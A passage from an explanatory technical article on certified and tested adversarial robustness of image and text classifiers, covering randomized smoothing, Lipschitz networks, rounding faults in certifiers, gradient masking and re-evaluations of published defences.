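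$$\frac{\text{density of } z \text{ around } x+\delta}{\text{density of } z \text{ around } x}=\exp\!\left(\frac{\delta^T(z-x)-\|\delta\|_2^2/2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

which depends only on how far $z$ lies in the direction of $\delta$. The base classifier can give class B to only a share $1-p$ of the noisy copies of $x$. It takes away the most votes at $x+\delta$ if it gives class B to the points where this ratio is highest, which are those farthest along $\delta$. This is the reasoning behind the Neyman–Pearson lemma in statistics. The worst base classifier is therefore linear. Its boundary is perpendicular to $\delta$ and lies at a distance of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from $x$.

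The point $x+\delta$ is closer to that boundary by $\|\delta\|_2$. So for any base classifier at all, the share of votes for class A at $x+\delta$ is at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

This is more than half as long as

$$\|\delta\|_2<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

For $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.99$, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16. A perturbation of length 0.5 leaves class A with at least 91% of the votes, and one of length 1 leaves it with at least 63%. With more than two classes, the radius is $\frac\sigma2(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B))$, where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares of the two most common classes.

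If the base classifier is linear, noise is equally likely to push an input towards the boundary or away from it, so the vote always agrees with the base classifier. An input at distance $\Delta$ from the boundary has $p=\Phi(\Delta/\sigma)$, and the certified radius is exactly $\Delta$. Ford and colleagues used this formula to infer the distance to the boundary from the error rate in noise. If the base classifier isn't linear, the formula still gives a certificate for the vote.

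The ReLU version of the toy network shows that little is lost when the boundary is nearly flat. With $\sigma=1$, the network gives 99.86% of noisy copies of the origin a positive score, so the certified radius is 2.998. In general, the vote may be robust beyond the certified radius, but $p$ alone is not enough to prove a larger one, because the base classifier might be linear.

Smoothing also produces a Lipschitz classifier. Two other groups showed that $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p(x))$, where $p(x)$ is the share of votes for a class, changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. Averaging over noise thus limits how fast the output can change, as LipNeXt does with orthogonal matrices, but it works with any architecture, including networks with attention.

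The base classifier has to work on very noisy images. For a photograph of about 150,000 numbers, noise with $\sigma=0.5$ has a typical length of 194, about 167 times the certified radius of 1.16. A network trained only on clean images would mostly fail on such inputs, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. Higher resolution makes this easier. Averaging each four-by-four block of pixels shrinks independent noise by a factor of four, so a 224-by-224 image with $\sigma=0.5$ is at least as readable as a 56-by-56 image with $\sigma=0.125$.

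### What sampling costs

We can't compute $p$ exactly for a network, so the certificate uses a lower confidence bound on $p$ from samples. Cohen and colleagues first classify 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning class, then 100,000 more to estimate its share. The second set has to be new because reusing the samples that picked the winner would bias the estimate upwards. The procedure allows a 0.1% chance that the certified radius is too large, and it abstains if the bound on $p$ isn't above one half.

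Even a perfect vote has a limited certificate. If all $n$ copies have the same class, the bound on $p$ at failure probability $\alpha$ is $\alpha^{1/n}$, so the largest radius that can be certified is

$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\alpha^{1/n}).$$

For 100,000 samples and a failure probability of 0.1%, the limit is $3.81\sigma$, even if the base classifier gives every input the same class, so that the true radius is infinite. Cohen and colleagues round the limit to $4\sigma$, but certifying $4\sigma$ would take about 220,000 samples, and $5\sigma$ about 24 million. A larger $\sigma$ raises the limit but makes the images harder to classify.

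The limit also shows a mistake in the paper's summary of its ImageNet results. The summary gives $\sigma=0.5$ as the best setting at radius 2, but with 100,000 samples that setting can't certify any radius above 1.91. The entry probably belongs to the classifier with $\sigma=1$.

Hu and colleagues object that a certificate with any chance of being wrong is unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that reducing this chance takes many more samples. The second objection seems overstated. With the same 100,000 samples, lowering the failure probability from one in a thousand to one in a billion reduces the limit only from $3.81\sigma$ to $3.53\sigma$. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy hardly depends on the failure probability.

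Their objection to the computing time is stronger. On a 2018-era graphics card, certifying one image took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet. Prediction without a certificate was much faster, taking 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image with 100 noisy copies of each, though the procedure abstained on 12% of the images.

### How much can these methods certify?

The table shows certified accuracy under $\ell_2$. The radius 0.14 is 36/255, a common choice for Lipschitz networks. "Synthetic" means that the training data included images from a generative model.

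| Data | Classifier | Radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet, 68 million parameters | 0.14 | 81.6% | 70.6% | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet, synthetic | 0.14 | 87.2% | 78.3% | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, 256 million | 0.14 | 85.0% | 73.2% | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, 512 million, synthetic | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% | 1 |
| ImageNet | BRONet, 86 million, synthetic | 0.14 | 52.3% | 40.7% | 1 |
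| ImageNet | LipNeXt, 2 billion | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% | 1 |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt, 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | 1 |
| ImageNet | Smoothing, 2019 | 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 100,100 |
| ImageNet | Smoothing, 2019 | 1 | 57% | 37% | 100,100 |

These radii are small. A perturbation of 36/255 can change one colour value of one pixel by 36 of its 255 levels. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, it changes each value by about two thirds of a level, and over an ImageNet image by less than a tenth of a level. Certified accuracy also drops quickly as the radius grows. For the best LipNeXt model on CIFAR-10, it falls from 81.7% at 36/255 to 55.8% at 108/255.

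The two LipNeXt results for ImageNet come from separately trained networks. Training for radius 1 instead of 0.14 lowered clean accuracy from 57.0% to 41.0%. In smoothing, $\sigma$ controls a similar trade-off.

At radius 1 on ImageNet, the 2019 smoothed classifier certifies 37% of images, while the 2026 Lipschitz network certifies only 22.4% despite having two billion parameters. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reports 56.1% for smoothing at radius 0.14 with 2,000 passes per image, compared with 41.2% for LipNeXt. The comparison isn't exact, because the smoothing certificates are probabilistic and Cohen and colleagues tested only 500 ImageNet images, but the differences are large. Smoothing has also improved since 2019. Newer versions clean each noisy copy with a diffusion model, which is trained to remove noise from images, before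 the classifier labels it.

Lipschitz networks require thousands of times less computation, and their certificates hold with certainty if the computed Lipschitz constant is valid. Their certified accuracy is also improving. An earlier Lipschitz network with 51 million parameters certified 14.2% of ImageNet images at radius 1. Size explains only part of the gain, since doubling LipNeXt from one to two billion parameters raised certified accuracy by about one percentage point at either radius.

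On CIFAR-10 without synthetic data, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at radius 0.42 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute such losses to overfitting on a small dataset, and adding synthetic images raised certified accuracy at every radius they tested.

Zargarbashi and colleagues reduce the computation that smoothing needs by accepting a weaker guarantee. They calibrate a quick test on a sample of unlabelled images so that, averaged over future inputs, it has at most a 5% chance of approving a prediction that a perturbation has flipped. On ImageNet, the test approved 56% of images and needed 51 passes per image, nearly all of them to choose the label. Full smoothing approved 70% and needed 2,000 passes per image. Unlike a certificate, the guarantee does not apply to any individual image,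 and it assumes that the original images come from the same distribution as the calibration sample. An adversary who can choose which images to perturb could pick the ones that the test gets wrong.

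## What does a certificate for a deep network leave unguaranteed?

A valid certificate doesn't prove that the predicted class is correct, that it will stay the same under other kinds of small changes, or that the program running on a real computer behaves like the network in the proof.

### Stable but wrong

Certificates for wrong answers are common on hard tasks. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) applies a Lipschitz certifier to 500,000 test cases from HIGGS, a two-class task in particle physics. The network classified 71.9% of the cases correctly and the certifier certified 82.9%, but only 62.7% were both correct and certified. About 20% of the cases, roughly 100,000, therefore had a certificate for a wrong answer.

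The certificate is still weak evidence that the answer is right. Going by Murray's figures, the network was correct on 76% of the certified cases and 54% of the others. But the true label of a new input is unknown when the classifier runs, and Brau and colleagues know of no method that comes close to certifying correctness without it.

### Changes outside the ball

A digit classifier might have a Euclidean certificate of 0.3 on images whose pixels range from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Changing a single pixel from black to mid-grey is a perturbation of length 0.5, which is outside the certified ball. A white 5-by-5 sticker on a black background is a perturbation of length 5. Moving a 20-pixel-tall vertical stroke one pixel sideways turns 20 pixels from black to white and another 20 from white to black, a perturbation of length √40, or about 6.3. The classifier may classify all of these images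 correctly, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it. Proving robustness to stickers or rotations requires a threat model that includes them.

A certificate also becomes much weaker when we convert it to another norm. With $d$ features, a Euclidean certificate of radius $r$ guarantees an $\ell_\infty$ radius of only $r/\sqrt d$. For a 784-pixel image of a digit, a Euclidean radius of 0.3 becomes an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.0107, which is less than three of the 255 brightness steps.

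### When the right answer changes inside the ball

A larger certified radius covers more changes to the input, but some of them may be changes that ought to alter the class. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call a classifier's failure to respond to such changes excessive invariance. In one photograph they replace a goldfinch with a pineapple, a perturbation of Euclidean length 19. Random noise of the same length is too faint to notice. A classifier that labels the original photograph correctly, with a robust radius of 20, also labels the pineapple a goldfinch. If the radius is below 19, an imperceptible change might flip the class.

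Euclidean distance between two images doesn't measure how much their content differs. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance that does is as hard as the classification task. If images of the same class were always closer together than images of different classes, giving each image the label of its nearest neighbour would solve the task perfectly.

They tested the problem on MNIST digits with $\ell_\infty$ perturbations. For each of 100 digits, a program searched the training images of other classes for the closest match after small shifts and rotations, then altered the digit to resemble it without changing any pixel by more than ε. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and a label counted as changed if at least 70% of them agreed on a new one. At ε = 0.4, the program's alterations changed the label of 37% of its digits, and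 the researcher's changed 88%.

Tramèr and colleagues then ran a classifier with a certified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4 on these images. As expected from its certificates, it gave the original label to 96% of the automated examples, but it matched the human labels on only 63% of them and on 12% of the handmade examples. The proof behind the 87% figure is correct, but the figure is misleading because it is calculated by assuming that the original label is right throughout each ball.

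An ε of 0.4 is very large because it lets an attacker dim white strokes to 0.6 and raise the black background to 0.4. At ε = 0.3, the program changed 21% of labels. On the images whose labels changed, an ordinary network's labels matched people's 33% of the time, while those of a network trained against attacks of that size never did. This comparison uses only about 21 images, but training against larger perturbations consistently lowered agreement with people, and the drop began at ε below 0.1.

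Tramèr and colleagues argue that the dataset explains why so much invariance does not hurt accuracy on ordinary test digits. MNIST digits are centred, upright and almost purely black and white, so crude features work better on them than on handwriting in general. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue to an 8 in MNIST, and it remains useful under perturbations of 0.4. Training on shifted and rotated digits made the networks agree with people more often, though still less often than an ordinary network did.

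For photographs, this is mostly not yet a problem. The ImageNet certificates described earlier have radii of about 0.14 to 1, far below the size of the perturbation that turned a goldfinch into a pineapple, which was 19. Replacing a smaller object takes a smaller perturbation, but certified radii are currently more often too small than too large.

### From test images to new ones

Certified accuracy on a test set is only an estimate of certified accuracy on new inputs, so it has sampling error. For example, the 49% that Cohen and colleagues measured on 500 ImageNet images has a 95% confidence interval of about 45% to 53%, assuming new images come from the same distribution.

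A user can also compute a certificate for each new input, but an adversary may already have perturbed that input. If the received input has a certificate of radius $r$ and the adversary moved it by at most $r$, the original lies inside the certified ball and has the same class. However, the perturbation can lower a Lipschitz certificate by as much as $r$, so the original needs a certified radius of $2r$ to guarantee that $r$ is left after the attack. An adversary who can't change the class may still be able to make the system reject the input for lack of a certificate.

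A smoothing certificate applies to the exact majority vote, but a program can only estimate that vote by sampling. If $\sigma$ is 0.5 and class A has 99% of the votes, a perturbation of length 1.1 is within the certified radius of 1.16 but can reduce A's share to 55%. With two classes, a vote over 100 noisy copies of the input then picks the wrong class about 13% of the time. Cohen and colleagues abstain from close votes, which usually replaces the wrong answer with no answer. Their certificates also each have a failure probability of up to 0.1%, so 10,000 of them could include ten false ones on average.

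### Guarantees that hold on average

The quick test that Zargarbashi and colleagues calibrate has only a marginal guarantee, which is a limit on the error rate averaged over inputs. For perturbations $\delta$ of size up to $r$, they guarantee

$$\Pr\big[\,f(x+\delta)\ne f(x)\ \text{ and the test approves } x+\delta\,\big]\le\alpha .$$

The probability covers the choice of the original image, the calibration sample and the noise in the test.

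The test adds noise to the image once and approves the prediction if the network's score for the class is above a threshold. To set the threshold, they run full smoothing on 200 to 500 unlabelled images and count those that the test approves but the full certificate rejects. An adversary could raise this rate, so they lower the permitted rate with the same formula that gives the smoothing certificate. For $\alpha$ = 5%, $\sigma$ = 0.5 and $r$ = 0.14, the permitted rate is

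$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(0.05)-0.14/0.5\big)\approx 2.7\% .$$

On ImageNet the measured rate was 2.3%. At radius 0.75 the permitted rate falls to 0.08%. The calibration rule adds one false approval to the count as a precaution, so showing a rate that low would take more than 1,200 images. That is probably why the paper reports no result for the basic version of the method at this radius.

The 5% limit is a share of all images, not of approved ones. If the test approves 56% of images, up to 9% of its approvals could be false without breaking the guarantee. The errors could also be concentrated in one group: if a class makes up 2% of the inputs, the test could wrongly approve every image in it and stay within the limit. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest using the method for jobs that can tolerate some errors, such as auditing large datasets, or as a first filter. In their ImageNet experiment,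 running the full certificate only on images that the test rejected took an average of 829 passes per image instead of 2,000. These uses seem sensible, but the method is a poor fit where a single failure would do serious harm.

### Edits to a text

Zargarbashi and colleagues also worked with text, where the threat model allows up to a set number of token edits. A token is a word or part of a word, and an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. They applied CERT-ED, a 2024 smoothing method, to a language model that sorts news articles into four topics. A certificate for three edits guarantees that no combination of up to three edits changes the predicted topic. CERT-ED certified 89.3% of articles at one edit, 61.8% at three and 14.6% at five.

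The number of edits is an even rougher guide to meaning than Euclidean distance is for images. A few extra words rarely change the topic of a news article, but they can reverse the sentiment of a review. If a sentiment classifier has a certificate for one edit at "the film was good", it must give "the film was not good" the same label. A paraphrase can keep the meaning while replacing most of the tokens, and adding one sentence usually takes more than five edits. The certificate also covers only a choice among four labels, not the free text that a chatbot writes.

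If the threat model allows only some kinds of edit, a certificate computed on the received text has to cover the reverse of those edits. For example, when an adversary can only insert tokens, the original text differs from the received text by deletions, so the certificate has to cover deletions.

Lipschitz certificates face a further obstacle in language models, because the slope of standard attention has no upper limit. An attention layer replaces each token's numbers with a weighted average over all the tokens, and the weights depend on products of those same numbers. Take three tokens, each represented by a single number, with values $x$, $t$ and $-t$. In the simplest attention layer, the new value of the first token is

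$$\frac{x\,e^{x^2}+t\,e^{xt}-t\,e^{-xt}}{e^{x^2}+e^{xt}+e^{-xt}} .$$

At $x=0$ the output's slope is $(1+2t^2)/3$, which is 67 for $t=10$ and 6,667 for $t=100$. Since $t$ can be arbitrarily large, no single constant bounds the slope everywhere. The square arises because the other tokens affect the output through both the weights and the values being averaged. If we restrict the inputs to a bounded range, there is a constant that bounds the slope, but it grows with the square of the range.

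### Rounding in the certifier

Certificate proofs assume exact real numbers, but computers round every number to a fixed number of digits. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting A-Round Guarantees*, show that this rounding can make a computed radius slightly too large, even for a linear classifier with the exact formula $|w^Tx+b|/\|w\|_2$. Their attack moves the input straight towards the boundary by the computed radius, then tries thousands of neighbouring values that differ only in the last digits.

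The computed length of a perturbation is also rounded, so Jin and colleagues count successful attacks under two threat models. The weak model requires only the computed length to be within the radius, while the strong model requires the true length to be.

| Classifier | Success, weak model | Success, strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers | over 50% | about 5% |
| Linear support vector machines on pairs of digits | up to 23% | up to 0.16% |
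| Network with 100 hidden units | about 15% | not tested |

An exact verifier wrongly certified the network as robust for 1,531 of 9,671 digits. Each digit was tested at exactly the distance of an adversarial perturbation already found for it.

Most of these violations do little harm. The errors can be as small as the 13th decimal place, and when a certificate is exact, an adversarial perturbation exists just beyond the radius anyway. But subtracting a small safety margin from every radius isn't always enough, because the rounding error in the radius reached about 1,000 on a linear classifier with feature values of about three billion.

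Jin and colleagues propose interval arithmetic as a remedy. The program stores a lower and an upper bound for each number, always rounds the lower one down and the upper one up, and reports the lower end of the final interval as the certified radius. This cut the attack's success rate to zero in both threat models on random linear classifiers, but they didn't test it on networks.

### Faults in the code

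An ordinary programming error can do much more damage. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) examines the certifier for GloRo, a training method introduced in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021). GloRo keeps a network's Lipschitz bound small during training and then uses it to certify predictions.

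The certifier uses power iteration to estimate how far each layer can stretch a vector. This method repeatedly multiplies a vector by the layer's matrix and its transpose, then rescales the result to length 1. The code added $10^{-9}$ to the length before rescaling to avoid dividing by zero. If the weights are tiny, the vector is much shorter than $10^{-9}$, so it shrinks with every step, and so does the estimate.

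Tobler and colleagues exploited this with an ordinary, non-robust digit-classification network. They repeatedly halved the weights in one layer and doubled those in the next, which leaves the true constant essentially unchanged. The certifier then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at a Euclidean radius of 1.58. An attack found adversarial perturbations within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images.

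They found two more faults. The certifier approved, at any radius, any input that gave all classes equal scores, although such an input lies exactly on the decision boundary. Rounding could turn the Lipschitz constant of a network with extremely small weights into zero, after which the certifier approved everything.

Fixing these errors wouldn't have been enough, because power iteration approaches the true value from below and a certificate needs an upper bound. The replacement uses Gram iteration, which approaches it from above:

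$$M_0=M,\qquad M_{i+1}=M_i^TM_i,\qquad \|M\|\le\|M_n\|_F^{1/2^n},$$

where $\|M\|$ is the largest singular value and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Each step squares the singular values, and taking the root at the end shrinks the overestimate. For the 100-by-100 identity matrix, whose true value is 1, the bound is 10 at the start and 1.0006 after 12 steps.

Tobler and colleagues wrote the new certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and used exact fractions instead of rounded numbers. On a digit network with GloRo training, it certified 95.74% of test images at radius 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the old program. But computing the constants for a CIFAR-10 network took 19 hours. The certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without intercepts, and its proof still treats the network itself as if it computed with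 real numbers.

### Rounding in the network

Murray tested whether that last assumption matters. A Lipschitz certificate is usually well below the true radius, and this slack might absorb any rounding in the network. Murray found false certificates on three normally trained networks, but only at radii of about two millionths or less. A search over ordinary 8-bit images found none at the radii people use.

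Murray then tampered with the digit network by adding one million to every unit in the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel. In 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so rounding hides small differences between scores. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the Dafny certifier still issued certificates for 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. For 24 of those, Murray found an image within the radius that the network classified differently. The same change to a CIFAR-10 network produced 370 false certificates, 7.9% of the total.

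A larger Lipschitz constant can't fix this, because rounding can make the output jump however close two inputs are. Murray's certifier instead requires the winning score to lead each rival by more than

$$L\,\varepsilon+E,$$

where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the gap between the two scores and $E$ bounds the effect of rounding on that gap throughout the ball. It rejected every certificate that Murray had shown to be false. With 32-bit numbers, certified accuracy on the untampered networks fell from 95.4% to 95.2% for digits, but from 36.0% to 17.0% for CIFAR-10. Measuring the network's rounding errors with a 64-bit run brought the CIFAR-10 figure back up to 27.5%, and a network that runs entirely in 64-bit arithmetic loses nothing. A proof assistant has checked the theory, but not the Python program that implements it.

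The bound $E$ assumes that the computer rounds each operation in the standard way. Machines may also use different precision or add numbers in a different order, which can change the result. In 64-bit arithmetic, $2^{53}+1-2^{53}$ can come out as 0, while $2^{53}-2^{53}+1$ gives 1. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) presents networks with a hidden switch that detects such differences. These networks behave normally in exact arithmetic but misclassify inputs on a chosen kind of machine. Every verifier tested in the paper was vulnerable. Interval arithmetic alone doesn't solve this, because an interval computed for one order of additions may not contain the result of another.

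The attacks by Murray and by Szász and colleagues require control over the network's weights, so they mainly endanger people who download a model from someone they don't trust and rely on a certifier to check it.

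## Why do tests overstate the robustness of deep networks?

Few deep networks have useful certificates, so researchers mostly test them by attack. A failed attack doesn't prove that every other attack would fail, so the empirical robust accuracy is either exact or too high, and it can only fall as attacks improve. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that the designer of a defence has to show that no attack can work, while an attacker needs to find only one that does.

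Attacks can miss the nearest boundary point even when the classifier has no defence. On the ellipse, following the gradient reached the boundary at a distance of 1, although the robust radius was 0.816. Defences often make the search for the nearest point much harder without moving the boundary.

### How gradient masking works

The most common attack on a deep network is projected gradient descent (PGD). It uses a loss that is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The attack computes the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction in which changing the input raises the loss fastest. It takes a small step in that direction, returns to the permitted ball if it has left it, and repeats. If the gradient is zero or points in a useless direction, a problem called gradient masking, the attack fails even if the decision boundary is close to the input.

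Tests can overstate the robustness of a linear classifier too. The score $s = 10 - x - y$ is 4 at (3, 3), which the usual formula, $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, converts to a probability of 0.982. The standard loss is $-\log p$, and its gradient at (3, 3) is $(1-p,\,1-p)$, or (0.018, 0.018), which points straight at the boundary.

Multiplying the score by 5 leaves the boundary and the robust radius of 2.83 unchanged. But the score at (3, 3) is now 20, so $p$ differs from 1 by only two billionths. A 32-bit number can't hold that difference, so the program rounds $p$ to 1 and computes a gradient of exactly zero. The attack never leaves (3, 3), even if we allow a perturbation of size 100.

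Ordinary training rewards high scores for the correct class, so a network can end up in this state by accident. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a CIFAR-10 network whose computed gradient was zero for almost every pixel. An attack using the standard loss lowered its accuracy only from 81.3% to 79.7%, while a combination of attacks lowered it to 40.2%. Dividing all the scores by a constant was enough to make the standard attack much more effective. (The network's designers had reported 43.2%, so the standard loss hadn't misled them.)

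Croce and Hein propose a loss that rescaling cannot affect:

$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_y$ is the score of the correct class and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by 5 changes the top and bottom of the fraction equally.

Athalye and colleagues describe three ways in which a defence's design can mask gradients:

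- It may contain a step that has no useful slope. One defence, called thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones and four zeros. Small changes to the pixel usually leave the row unchanged.
- It may be random. A gradient computed for one random draw can be useless for the next.
- It may run a long computation before classifying, such as repairing the image with a generative model. The gradient can shrink to nothing or blow up along the way.

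The countermeasures are fairly general. When computing the gradient, an attacker can replace the step that obstructs it with a smooth approximation, or average the gradient over many random draws. Averaging also works on some defences that aren't random. The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the largest outputs of each layer, which makes the scores jump when the input changes by less than 0.1%. The gradient at any one point is then uninformative, but the average gradient over a neighbourhood still leads to adversarial perturbations.

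### Two rounds of re-testing

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. None came with a proof, and all were supposed to withstand an attacker who knew everything about the network except its random draws. Seven relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these completely and one partly, within the limits each paper had set for the attacker. The other two used forms of adversarial training, and their claims held up. The better-known one, by Madry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.031.

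Tests can overstate robustness even when they use adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence being tested. By 2020, nearly all new defence papers included such tests. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) nevertheless circumvented thirteen defences from three leading conferences using existing techniques. The original evaluations had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without adjusting it to the new one.

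The table gives accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attack for some of the defences in the two studies.

| Defence | Data and ε | Claimed | Re-tested | Re-tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 50% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 80% | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
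| Repair by a generative model | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 46% | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.0% | 0.16% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Ensemble with error-correcting codes | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 57% | under 5% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Ensemble trained for diversity | CIFAR-10, 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Mixing the input with other images | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | about 57% | 43.9% | Tramèr and colleagues |
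| One adversarially trained detector per class | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 55% | 37% | Tramèr and colleagues |

The ensemble trained for diversity had little or no gradient masking. Its designers had stopped their attacks too early, after 10 steps. With the network unchanged, tripling the step size lowered its accuracy from 48% to 26%. Running 50 steps lowered it to 20%, and 250 steps to 10%. Attacking each image three times lowered it to 7%, and adding repeated runs of a different kind of attack lowered it to zero.

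The image-mixing defence fell to 43.9% accuracy under attack, only 1.4 points above what the underlying network scores without mixing. Some defences made adversarial training less effective. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training ended at 30%, compared with 47% for adversarial training alone. Adversarial training uses an attack to find the perturbations it trains on. If a defence weakens that attack, the network never learns to resist the perturbations the attack missed. Brau and colleagues describe this as minimising only a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

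The detectors in the last row lost 18 points, but Tramèr and colleagues doubt that a better attack would lower the figure much further. The defence is simple, and adding more steps and restarts to the attack lowered the figure by only about one more point. They acknowledge that this is a judgement, because the defence has no certificate.

Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they tested, but they chose those defences to illustrate different ideas, so their result can't be used to estimate how often defences fail. Croce and Hein ran a fixed set of attacks on a broader sample of 49 deterministic models, and for 48 of them measured lower robust accuracy than the designers had reported. The drop was about 4 percentage points for a typical model, but it exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. Randomized defences did worse, with drops of more than 10 points in seven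 of nine results. So most published figures for ordinary adversarial training were slightly too high, while a minority of figures, often for more unusual defences, were much too high.

The one model whose reported figure Croce and Hein couldn't lower had already been tested with an attack that used 180 restarts of 200 steps each. Designers can test their own models properly, but doing so takes a lot of computation and a real effort to break them.

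### Signs that an attack has failed

Some results are impossible or very unlikely unless the attack is broken. Athalye and colleagues suggest looking for these:

- A single large step beats many small ones.
- An attack without access to the gradient beats one that has it.
- Random sampling finds adversarial perturbations that the gradient search missed.
- Raising ε doesn't raise the success rate.
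- Some images survive even when there is no limit on the perturbation.

Such a check can be conclusive, as it is for the ensemble with error-correcting codes. The paper that proposed the ensemble reported nearly 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.5. If pixels range from 0 to 1, an attacker can then turn every image into the same uniform grey. The classifier must give that grey image a single label, which is wrong for nine tenths of the test set. No classifier can therefore have a robust accuracy above 10% at this ε, so the attack must have missed adversarial examples for at least about 30% of the images. The paper cited the same accuracy curve as evidence against gradient masking, because accuracy fell quickly at first.

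If a network's measured robustness exceeds an upper limit that holds for any classifier, the attack used in the test must have missed some adversarial examples. The limit may still be too loose to show how robust a network can be.

Reported results can also contain less formal warning signs. Thermometer encoding had a reported accuracy of 80% against an attack that used the network's gradient, but only 67% on adversarial images made for a different network. The second attack should have done worse because it had less information. Another defence had a claimed accuracy of over 75% on digits when an attacker could change 55 pixels, although other researchers had found that changing 25 pixels is enough to change people's answers.

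Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) turned this experience into a checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They advise designers to state the threat model precisely, attack the whole defence at once, try several dissimilar attacks, check that doubling the number of attack steps doesn't make the attack more successful, plot accuracy against ε until accuracy reaches zero, and publish their code and trained models. When Athalye and colleagues re-tested the 2018 defences, they spent five times as long re-implementing them as attacking them.

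Carlini and colleagues call the items "neither necessary nor sufficient". They expect some useless defences to pass every item, and note that adversarial training, one of the strongest defences known, had not met all of them. They mainly advise designers to try as hard as they can to break their own defences, which is difficult to enforce. The thirteen defences of 2020 suggest that better habits help only partly.

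Two papers from 2022 examine how attacks fail. One of them, *Indicators of Attack Failure* by Pintor and colleagues, defines six measurements that a program can make while an attack runs, such as whether the gradient is zero and whether the search has stopped improving. Attacks commonly find an adversarial perturbation partway through, keep searching, and return a later point that no longer works.

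Zimmermann and colleagues, in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, test attacks by slightly modifying the network so that every test image is certain to have an adversarial perturbation within the limit. A sound attack should find these perturbations. For eleven of thirteen published defences, the original attack failed this test, while the stronger attacks that later broke those defences passed. The test is probably the closest thing attacks have to a calibration. But passing shows only that an attack works on the modified network, and perturbations in the original network may be harder to find.

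### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein used a set of four attacks called AutoAttack, which has become the standard test for image classifiers. It counts an image as broken if any of the attacks succeeds. Two are versions of PGD, one with the standard loss and one with the rescaling-proof loss. Both start with large steps, halve the step size when progress slows, and then restart from the best point so far. The third attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the class. The fourth changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help, so it needs no gradient.

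Using four attacks matters because any single one can fail badly. On one CIFAR-10 network, PGD with the standard loss left 89.5% of images correctly classified, while PGD with the other loss left none. The attack settings are the same for every network, so designers can't weaken the test by choosing poor ones.

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test. With it, they measured 18.5% accuracy for a k-winners-take-all network, whereas Tramèr and colleagues used an adaptive attack to reduce accuracy to 0.16% at nearly the same ε. The two networks may have had different settings, but the gap is large. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy worked on all thirteen defences.

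A hand-made attack isn't always stronger than AutoAttack, though. Both groups tested ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs them. With adversarial training, ME-Net's accuracy was 32% under the attack by Tramèr and colleagues and 26.3% under AutoAttack. Without it, accuracy was 15% under their attack and 18.2% under AutoAttack. These are upper bounds on robust accuracy, so the lower number is the better estimate for each version.

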